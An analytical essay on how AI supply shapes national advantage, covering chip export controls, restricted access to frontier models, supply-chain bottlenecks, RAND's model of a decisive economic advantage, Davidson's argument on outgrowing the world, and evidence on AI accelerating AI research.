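Supplying AI can benefit a country by earning it money, giving its own firms and armed forces better access, and giving it power over other countries. The money is the easiest to estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a German insurer pays an American developer $100,000 a year for AI that saves it $300,000. Serving the insurer costs the developer $60,000, which leaves a profit of $40,000, and the American government takes about $8,000 of that in tax. Germany gains $200,000 and the United States $40,000. If no rival sold anything similar, the developer could charge $290,000. Germany would then gain $10,000 and the United States $230,000.

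How the gains are divided depends on how many developers sell models of similar quality. Several do now, so customers probably keep most of the gain, as European buyers of cheap computers did in the 1990s. But high fixed costs, which helped create dominant firms in other industries, could leave only one or two developers.

China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. That limits what the Chinese companies can spend on their next models. American developers pass much of their revenue on to suppliers of chips and data centres, and some of it reaches Taiwanese and Dutch companies through those suppliers.

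### Earlier and fuller access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered good enough at hacking to be dangerous. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. Anton Leicht reports in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that the first list included no firms or governments outside the United States. When Anthropic planned to add more organisations, Washington objected, citing security and a shortage of compute. By late May, he writes, a handful of American firms had a head start of about two months.

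He describes two further steps by the American government. An executive order gave it exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their public release. It then used its export-control powers in a dispute with Anthropic over cybersecurity, which in effect cut off worldwide access to Claude Fable 5, then the leading public model. Anthropic has since released a successor.

A Frankfurt bank is shut out of the model whether the reason is safety or national advantage. But the restriction may also make the bank safer, if an American company with access uses the model to find and fix a flaw in software that the bank uses too.

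Leicht argues that the effects of a permanent two-month lag could quickly compound, but simple arithmetic suggests a smaller effect on ordinary output. Suppose AI adds one percentage point a year to output per hour everywhere, and one country always gets new models two months late. Its output per hour will be about a sixth of a percent lower than without the lag, and that gap will not grow. With a nine-month lag, the gap would be three quarters of a percent. If AI added ten points a year, the two gaps would be roughly 1.7% and 7.5%.

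The loss compounds only if the country with early access uses the time to gain something the other cannot recover later, such as a patent, a dominant market position, a rival's secrets or a faster start on the next model. Early access is more likely to bring such gains in hacking and financial trading than in accounting.

The quantity of AI may matter more than its quality. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American advantage over China is mainly a lead of about nine to one in compute, rather than a few months of research. With more compute, a country can run more experiments at once and put more AI agents to work in its companies and, if necessary, its armed forces. Wang puts the compute lead at seven to one. Either ratio is much larger than a lag of six to nine months suggests, so Chinese developers have done a good deal with few chips. The chip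 shortage may therefore limit how many people and firms can use China's best models heavily more than it limits the quality of those models.

### The power to cut others off

American controls on chip exports are the best-established use of this power, though policy moved in both directions in 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules for certain chips. Officials now review applications to export these chips to China case by case, instead of starting from a presumption of refusal.

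On 31 May the Bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, confirmed that the licence requirement covers foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). The requirement therefore depends on a subsidiary's ownership rather than its location.

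Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad that they could not buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* explains. On 16 November the Bureau issued a rule to stop this. Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must now check whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls their customers, even indirectly. Exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need new licences, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The Commerce Department sees a high risk that buyers in these countries will pass the chips on. The rule took effect on 19 November, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports.

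Around the same time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). So at the start of December 2026, American officials were willing to license some chips for China while trying to stop Chinese companies from renting better chips elsewhere.

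The controls have leaked. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling. But the controls have also held China back. Epoch expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

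The damage from a cut-off depends on how far the customer has reorganised around AI. A firm that uses a chatbot to polish emails loses little when the service stops, but one that has rebuilt its billing around AI agents may no longer employ anyone who remembers the old procedure. Productivity economists recommend this kind of complementary investment, which Europe made too little of in the first wave of IT, but the countries that make the most of it will depend most on their suppliers. Fear of dependence may also slow adoption, since a cautious company could reasonably hesitate to dismantle its old system if a dispute in Washington might take away the new one.

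### Open models and falling costs

A developer cannot easily withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep running it. The open-weight models that Chinese companies publish therefore limit the harm an American cut-off could do to firms that don't need the most advanced AI.

These models have already weakened some of the April restrictions. Seven months later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a controlled test in which a Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.3, carried out serious attacks on a widely used web browser. Such attacks had previously required a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model. The same test failed on another browser, so the result does not show that GLM 5.3 equals Mythos Preview. It suggests that developers can delay the spread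 of a dangerous ability by months but probably not by years, which leaves time to fix some software but does not give any country a lasting monopoly.

Leicht doubts that open models will keep up. He thinks Chinese firms seem to be giving up open publication, and he expects their growing shortage of compute to leave them further behind. The release of GLM 5.3 is, for now, evidence against the first point. The second is more serious because the American share of new compute is rising. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* notes that industry constraints and Beijing's priorities lead Chinese developers to compete on more than model capability.

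American customers have had little price advantage, since ChatGPT subscriptions have cost about the same in Europe. Running AI is also becoming easier. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Small models are improving too. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, achieved comparable results on several tests. A modest-sized company could afford to run a model of that size itself.

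The separate cost of staying at the frontier is rising steeply. By You's estimate, Anthropic's spending on compute rose about 90-fold, from $433 million in 2023 to a yearly rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If both trends continue, more countries will be able to use good AI, but fewer will be able to build the best. More computing capacity does not guarantee lower prices, because demand may grow faster. A developer short of compute also has to decide whom to serve first.

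### Countries that hold a bottleneck

The United States cannot build frontier AI alone. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* identifies advanced chip wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the three main constraints on production. South Korea is a leading source of the memory.

*AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, traces the chip supply chain further back. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Japan makes roughly 90% of certain light-sensitive materials and polymers essential to chipmaking. China dominates the mining and processing of rare earths and has used export controls on them as leverage. Qatar supplies much of the helium that chip factories use. Iran's attempts to close the Strait of Hormuz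 disrupted that trade in early 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel.

Controlling a bottleneck brings income with little risk, but using that control as a threat is harder. If the Netherlands banned sales to America, ASML would lose many of its best customers, and the machines those customers already own would keep running for a while. A ban would also give every buyer a reason to finance a substitute, as American export controls gave China a reason to support Huawei. Substitutes take a long time to build, though. TSMC has promised $165 billion for factories in Arizona, yet the Council on Foreign Relations expects the United States to have only about 28% of leading chip manufacturing by 2032.

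A bottleneck also protects some of the countries that depend on it more than others. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of chips, so a crisis over Taiwan would probably hurt the Chinese economy more, at least through lost chip supplies. ASML gives the Dutch government some bargaining power, but that does little for Romania unless the Dutch use it on behalf of the whole EU.

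### A permanent periphery, or gains for strong users

Leicht thinks that most countries without frontier AI could end up permanently on the periphery, comfortable by today's standards but without influence. He assumes that AI keeps improving, that American developers earn most of the profits, and that AI eventually transforms the economy and warfare. These countries would still suffer the harms, because criminals and competitors with better AI could reach them from abroad. They could count on fewer of the benefits, because the United States could tax its developers, compensate its own workers and put American customers first.

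He thinks a middle power is most likely to end up on the periphery through a mistaken attempt at self-sufficiency. Its government favours domestic AI because it fears losing access to foreign AI. Its companies then work with worse tools and lose customers to foreign rivals, so the government protects them as well, and the protection spreads until reopening the economy would be too painful. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and later reopened successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time, while most of today's middle powers are ageing and growing slowly.

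He proposes that countries offer the United States something it needs. They could host data centres for American developers in exchange for guaranteed access to the models, and strengthen industries that AI will still need, such as precision manufacturing and drug production. An American government that broke such a deal would risk losing compute that its companies had already paid for. The deal protects the host less than it seems to, because the developer can move its software to another country much faster than the host can find another tenant.

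He also recommends Danish-style labour rules, which make it easy to dismiss workers but support them generously when they lose their jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish records so far provide little evidence that such rules speed up the gains from AI.

The Council on Foreign Relations argues instead that the United States and China will not necessarily gain most from AI, because using it well does not depend much on developing it. A country with good internet connections, electricity, data, competitive firms and a supportive government could grow quickly with models developed elsewhere. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore already rank above the United States in Microsoft's estimates of AI use. India has a large skilled workforce and a public system for digital identity and payments that AI services could run on, though it lacks data centres and reliable power. Ding's history of steam,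 machine tools and computers supports this view.

The argument has two weak points. Microsoft's ranking counts users, not what they produce, and the United Arab Emirates has not been shown to lead in productivity from AI. The list of conditions for success, from public finances to public opinion, is also so long that it could fit almost any result.

The disagreement depends largely on what a customer needs AI for. A supermarket may be able to run its stock control for years on a model from last spring. A bank defending its network needs AI at least as good as the attacker's, so being six months behind can be as bad as having nothing. Most of a modern economy is more like the supermarket, which favours countries that use AI well. Cybersecurity, trading and war are more like the bank, and in those areas Leicht's argument is convincing even if AI never transforms ordinary work.

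Strong users do best while several developers compete and a usable open model follows the frontier within a year. A country is more likely to end up on the periphery if compute is scarce enough for governments to ration it, if Chinese developers stop publishing their models, or if only one or two companies remain at the frontier. Access moved some way towards rationing in 2026, but mainly for models with dangerous abilities.

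Europe's experience so far suggests that supply is not the main problem. European workers have had much the same chatbots as Americans but used them less, so guaranteed access would not have closed that gap, although losing access would widen it. Supply is a bigger obstacle for the poorest countries. Low-income countries had less than 0.1% of the world's shared data-centre capacity in 2025, according to a World Bank report quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations. Most also control no bottleneck they could use in bargaining and have few large firms that would use AI intensively. Leicht writes mainly about middle powers, but his description may fit these countries better.

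## Models of whether a lead becomes permanent

Leicht's periphery is permanent only if the leading countries can stay ahead indefinitely, and past technological leads have not lasted. Britain lost its lead in machinery and the United States lost its dominance of semiconductors because rivals copied their technology and further improvements became harder to find. Some researchers think AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all the work humans can, could break this pattern. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

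*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, defines the term in its title as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore balance. The advantage depends on whether the gap is widening or closing, so a country can be far ahead without having a decisive advantage, or have one while only slightly ahead.

### Four gaps and what drives them

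Sytsma models two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them. The technology gap (x) is the difference in how good their AI is, the deployment gap (z) in how much work that AI does, the hardware gap (h) in chips, data centres and power, and the income gap (y) in output per head. Each gap is a logarithm, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

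Where firms invest quickly, the income gap equals x + z. Where they invest slowly, it starts at 70% of that sum, because capital earns the other 30% of income and takes years to build up. The other gaps change each year as follows:

change in x = φ + λx × x + β × z

change in z = ξ + ρ × x + λz × z − τ × (z − h)

change in h = ψ + μ × y + λh × h

The term with τ applies only when z is larger than h, meaning the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware advantage allows. In that case, h also replaces z in the equation for x, because firms learn only from AI they can run.

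| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 a year |
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on itself: negative if rivals catch up by copying, positive if better AI speeds up the making of better AI | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
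| β | How much using AI more improves it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much of a lead in income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Sytsma took the ranges for copying and adoption from research on earlier technologies, such as the four years smartphones took to go from 10% to 50% adoption. Nobody has measured β or ρ for AGI, so their ranges run from no effect to a very strong one.

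### When the gaps close

Suppose that hardware is plentiful and the head start has faded. Only technology and deployment then affect each other. If a and b are the rates at which the two gaps correct themselves (λx and λz without their minus signs), the equations become:

change in x = β × z − a × x

change in z = ρ × x − b × z

The technology gap shrinks when z/x is below a/β, and the deployment gap shrinks when z/x is above ρ/b. Both can shrink together only if some ratio satisfies both conditions, which requires ρ/b to be smaller than a/β. Multiplying out gives the condition for the gaps to close:

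a × b > β × ρ

If β × ρ is larger, both gaps instead widen when their ratio is within a certain range. The ratio always ends up in that range, because outside it one gap shrinks while the other widens until the ratio enters the range.

Sytsma gives parameter values for several possible futures. In the "scaling wall", AI stops improving much and rivals catch up quickly. Both correction rates are 0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The product of the corrections, 0.0625, is larger than the product of the feedbacks, 0.005, so the gaps halve about every four years. In the "development flywheel", the corrections are still fast, at 0.2 each, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The product of the corrections is then 0.04 and that of the feedbacks is 0.81, so the gaps widen. If the leader started 10% ahead in both technology and deployment, with no shortage of hardware, its income per head would be 100 times the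 follower's in about four and a half years.

That speed is a reason to doubt the setting, but the flywheel is still useful because it shows that the gap can grow even when the leader's AI doesn't improve itself and rivals copy quickly. If AI does improve itself, λx is positive, so a is negative and the condition fails whatever the other numbers are. Sytsma calls this case an intelligence explosion.

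### What a hardware limit adds

A country can't run AI on chips it doesn't have. Once hardware limits deployment, h takes the place of z, and the leader can widen its lead only by spending its extra income on more hardware. Writing c for the rate at which the hardware gap corrects itself, the same reasoning as before gives a new condition for the gaps to close:

a × (c − μ) > β × μ

The limit slows the flywheel but doesn't stop it. With μ at 0.1 and c at 0.2, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.09, and the gap in logarithms doubles about every four and a half years instead of every year. In a third setting, the "stable gap", the limit changes the outcome. Without it, the left side is 0.0225 and the right side is 0.08, so gaps widen. With it, the left side is 0.015 and the right side is 0.01, so gaps close, but they take about 32 years to halve. Followers might not notice the difference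 between such a gap and a permanent one.

Neither τ nor ρ appears in the new condition, so once chips are the limit, the long-run outcome doesn't depend on how keen firms are to use better AI or how severe the shortage's effects are. It depends on how quickly rivals copy technology and build hardware, how much developers learn from use, and how much of its income the leader reinvests. The United States has seven or nine times as much compute as China, a log gap of about 2, which is about the largest head start in hardware that the simulations allow.

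### How often the leader pulls away

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the unknown numbers for each run at random from the ranges in the table, with every value in a range equally likely. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment was either fast or slow, which makes eight combinations, with 500 runs of each.

In about 21% of the runs, the gaps were on course to close. In another 28% they were widening slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income per head was on average only 30% higher than the follower's, which is close to the present American lead over the euro area in output per hour. In the remaining 2,024 runs, or 51%, the leader ended up at least 100 times richer, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. Bontadini and colleagues projected a difference of 0.7 points for AI.

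A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. The share of runs reaching the 100-fold gap rose from 39% with three months' head start and slow investment to 62% with 24 months and fast investment. The share of runs in which the gaps were closing barely changed. With slow investment, the leader still pulled away, but later.

The 51% is the share of simulated runs that produced a 100-fold gap, not the probability of dominance, and Sytsma warns against reading it as a forecast. It depends heavily on the range assumed for λx, −0.30 to 0.50. Five eighths of that range is positive, so AI improves itself in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs by assumption. The 100-fold gap appeared in 1,942 of these runs (78%), but in only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5%). Someone who put the chance of self-improvement at one in ten but accepted the other assumptions would put the chance of a 100-fold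 gap at about 13%.

Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of those 82 runs, and the flywheel alone drove the other two. A leader that starts with the flywheel soon runs short of hardware. Sytsma's short summary for general readers, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with self-improvement and 14.5 years without it.

### Intervening early or late

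For each run that ended in a 100-fold gap, Sytsma went back to the moment when the leader was five times richer and let the follower respond. Under "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware, for example by controlling the supply of chips. Under "ecosystem containment", it keeps the leader's AI out of other countries through technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on access to platforms. The table shows how often each response prevented the 100-fold gap within 20 years.

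| Response, starting at a five-fold gap | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, AI improves itself | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Containment, AI improves itself | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Denial, no self-improvement | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Containment, no self-improvement | 10% | 15% | 19% |

The condition for hardware-limited gaps shows why containment does so little. Medium containment cuts ρ by 20%, cuts β by 10% and makes the deployment gap correct itself faster, but only the cut in β matters once chips are scarce. Medium denial changes all four parameters that matter. In the flywheel setting, the log gap doubles in four and a half years without either policy, in five years under containment and in more than twelve under denial.

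Sytsma concludes that a weak early response works better than a strong late one. The results support this best for self-improving AI, where strong denial prevented the 100-fold gap in only about a quarter of runs when it began early, and in far fewer when it began later. Without self-improvement, a modest delay did little to weaken strong denial. The simulated responses also cost the follower nothing, whereas a real government that restricted trade to stop a lead that would have faded anyway would make its country poorer for no benefit.

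The follower must also be able to withhold something from the leader. Few countries control a bottleneck in the chip supply, and a country that gets its AI from the leader would first have to cut its own firms off from that AI.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In RAND's model, the two blocs don't trade, and the follower doesn't act until the leader is well ahead. Tom Davidson considers trade and other countries' reactions in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. He calls his conclusions tentative.

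If all countries grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson argues that AGI could make growth rates themselves rise, because a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce still more output. Most economists don't expect this. In his simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy:

output after t years = Y ÷ (1 − k × Y × t)

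Here Y is the country's output at the start and k is a constant that is the same everywhere. As an invented example, suppose k is 0.02 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. At first they grow at 4% and 2% a year. After 20 years their outputs are 10 and about 1.7, and after 24 years they are 50 and about 1.9. In year 25 the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so it can apply only for a limited period, before resources run short.

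Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow roughly as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it cut itself off, the countries producing the other three quarters could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest without trading with them. He thinks the United States might reach about 70% if AI did for it what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

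No country can make everything it needs. Without Dutch chip-making machines, for example, the United States would have to work out how to build its own. Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, but he replies that a leading country growing fast enough could recover quickly, or could withdraw from trade gradually. This assumes that the fast growth has already begun, because at today's growth rates it would take decades to make up such a loss.

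Davidson finds technology leakage the most convincing objection. A follower can copy what the leader had to invent, and just by announcing its reasoning model o1 in 2024, OpenAI helped others build similar ones. American firms would also want to sell AI to foreigners, because AI would be worth most when combined with workers, factories and materials, most of which are outside the United States. Superintelligent software might direct German workers to build robots in German factories, leaving the robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson thinks a leader could outgrow the world only with such an effort. He can imagine such an effort if a small group seized power in the United States, or if a bloc of democracies tried to outgrow authoritarian countries.

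Leakage might matter less when growth is fast, though. If the leader's output doubled every year and others got the same technology nine months late, their output would be about 40% lower, even if they copied everything. The delay would shrink if followers still had access to good AI to do the copying, which would weaken this objection.

Davidson also considers whether members of a winning bloc would fear being cut off in turn. If 51 people out of 100 can cut off the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later cut off the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. To make its lead permanent, the winner might claim resources nobody yet owns, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

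He deliberately leaves out military responses, which may be the largest gap in his argument. Rivals that saw a country heading for 90% of world output would have strong reason to stop it first, by blockade, sabotage or war. Nuclear weapons also weaken the link between wealth and power. The American economy is roughly 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea, yet the United States cannot dictate to either. A much richer country might eventually develop a reliable defence against nuclear attack, but economic growth alone doesn't guarantee it. Sytsma likewise leaves open whether economic dominance would turn into military or political dominance.

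### If people remain necessary

Sytsma assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. Effective labour per person is 1 + η × A, where A is the amount of AI labour per person and η, between 1 and 16, is how productive it is compared with a human. A firm with bad managers and one with good managers would gain equally from the same AI, so σ in Bloom and colleagues' formula, the extra return that good management brings, would be zero. The model includes slow reorganisation only indirectly, as a gap in deployment that tends to close by itself.

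In an appendix to the RAND study, Sytsma relaxes this assumption by treating AI and people as imperfect substitutes. A decisive advantage remains possible in this version, but its speed and size depend on how much AI each bloc already uses. When AI does little of the work, feedbacks that depend on deployment are weaker. Sytsma derives these results with algebra and doesn't rerun the simulations, so we don't know how far the 51% would fall.

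The appendix's formula also covers the case where people remain essential, though Sytsma doesn't explore it. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace people with AI. The table uses the formula to show how much effective labour rises when a bloc adds 1% more AI.

| How AI and people combine | Little AI (η × A = 0.1) | Equal amounts (1) | Much AI (16) |
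|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 0.09% | 0.50% | 0.94% |
| Good but imperfect substitutes (elasticity 2) | 0.24% | 0.50% | 0.80% |
| Complements (elasticity 0.5) | 0.91% | 0.50% | 0.06% |

If AI and people are good substitutes, adding AI remains useful as it becomes abundant, and Sytsma's conclusions hold up fairly well. If they are complements, the return on more AI collapses because the leader runs out of people to check, decide or do whatever AI cannot. The appendix suggests multiplying the deployment feedback by figures like these. Multiplying by 0.06 reduces the flywheel's 0.81 to about 0.05, barely above the 0.04 needed to close the gaps. Self-improving AI could still widen the technology gap. The experiments on start-ups and older factories suggest that AI still needs complements in most established firms, though agents may change that.

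### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Everything therefore depends heavily on λx, and above all on whether it is positive. Sytsma bases the upper limit of 0.5 on an estimate that AI software now improves fast enough to double the effect of a given amount of compute every six months, or by 1.4 a year in logarithms. Automating AI research might speed this up three to six times, and Sytsma uses four, so the leader gains an extra 3 × 1.4 a year. The calculation then assumes that half of the extra progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of it survives copying by rivals:

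0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

The half has some support in earlier research, but the quarter is a guess. The result is also the wrong kind of quantity, because it is a fixed amount added to the gap each year, whereas λx is proportional to the existing gap. The two are equal only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. The limit of 0.5 is better read as a round number than as an estimate.

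By the companies' own figures, AI was doing much more research in late 2026 than a year earlier, but people still directed it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that AI agents in its research division worked 3.1 days for every day of human work. The company said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Yet a person had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures.

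Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, shows fast but uneven progress. Agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the complex code that runs finished models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the independent evaluator METR, concludes that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

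Google DeepMind seems to have given two different accounts of how much AI speeds up the company's progress. In October it reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not made this progress significantly faster. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. At the end of November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a significant factor in its recent gains (Faridi 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*), though he did not claim that the process ran on its own (Faisal 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Both statements may be true, because AI can help a company release four models in five weeks, as DeepMind did, without making each generation improve faster than the trend. A chief executive also has reason to stress good news.

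OpenAI's figures allow a rough comparison with RAND's assumption. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.85 times as fast. At March's 23%, it would go 1.3 times as fast. If a rival is seven months behind, about the distance between the leading American and Chinese developers, it would be working at the March speed. The leader's advantage would then be the difference between the two speeds, 0.55, compared with 3 in RAND's calculation. With that advantage, RAND's formula gives 0.10 instead of 0.53. If DeepMind's October report is the better guide, the figure is close to zero.

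Even a λx of 0.10 is generous, because researchers give agents the tasks that suit agents, and experiments take time and chips however quickly someone writes the code. When new security rules restricted work on one of OpenAI's models in August, researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models within a week, which suggests they had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on. Half of RAND's simulated runs assume a λx above 0.10.

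In RAND's model, however, any positive value eventually makes the gap widen, and Sytsma uses 0.10 to illustrate an intelligence explosion. The share of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete doubled in seven months, and the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The rival's agents will improve too, so the leader's advantage in research speed could grow or shrink.
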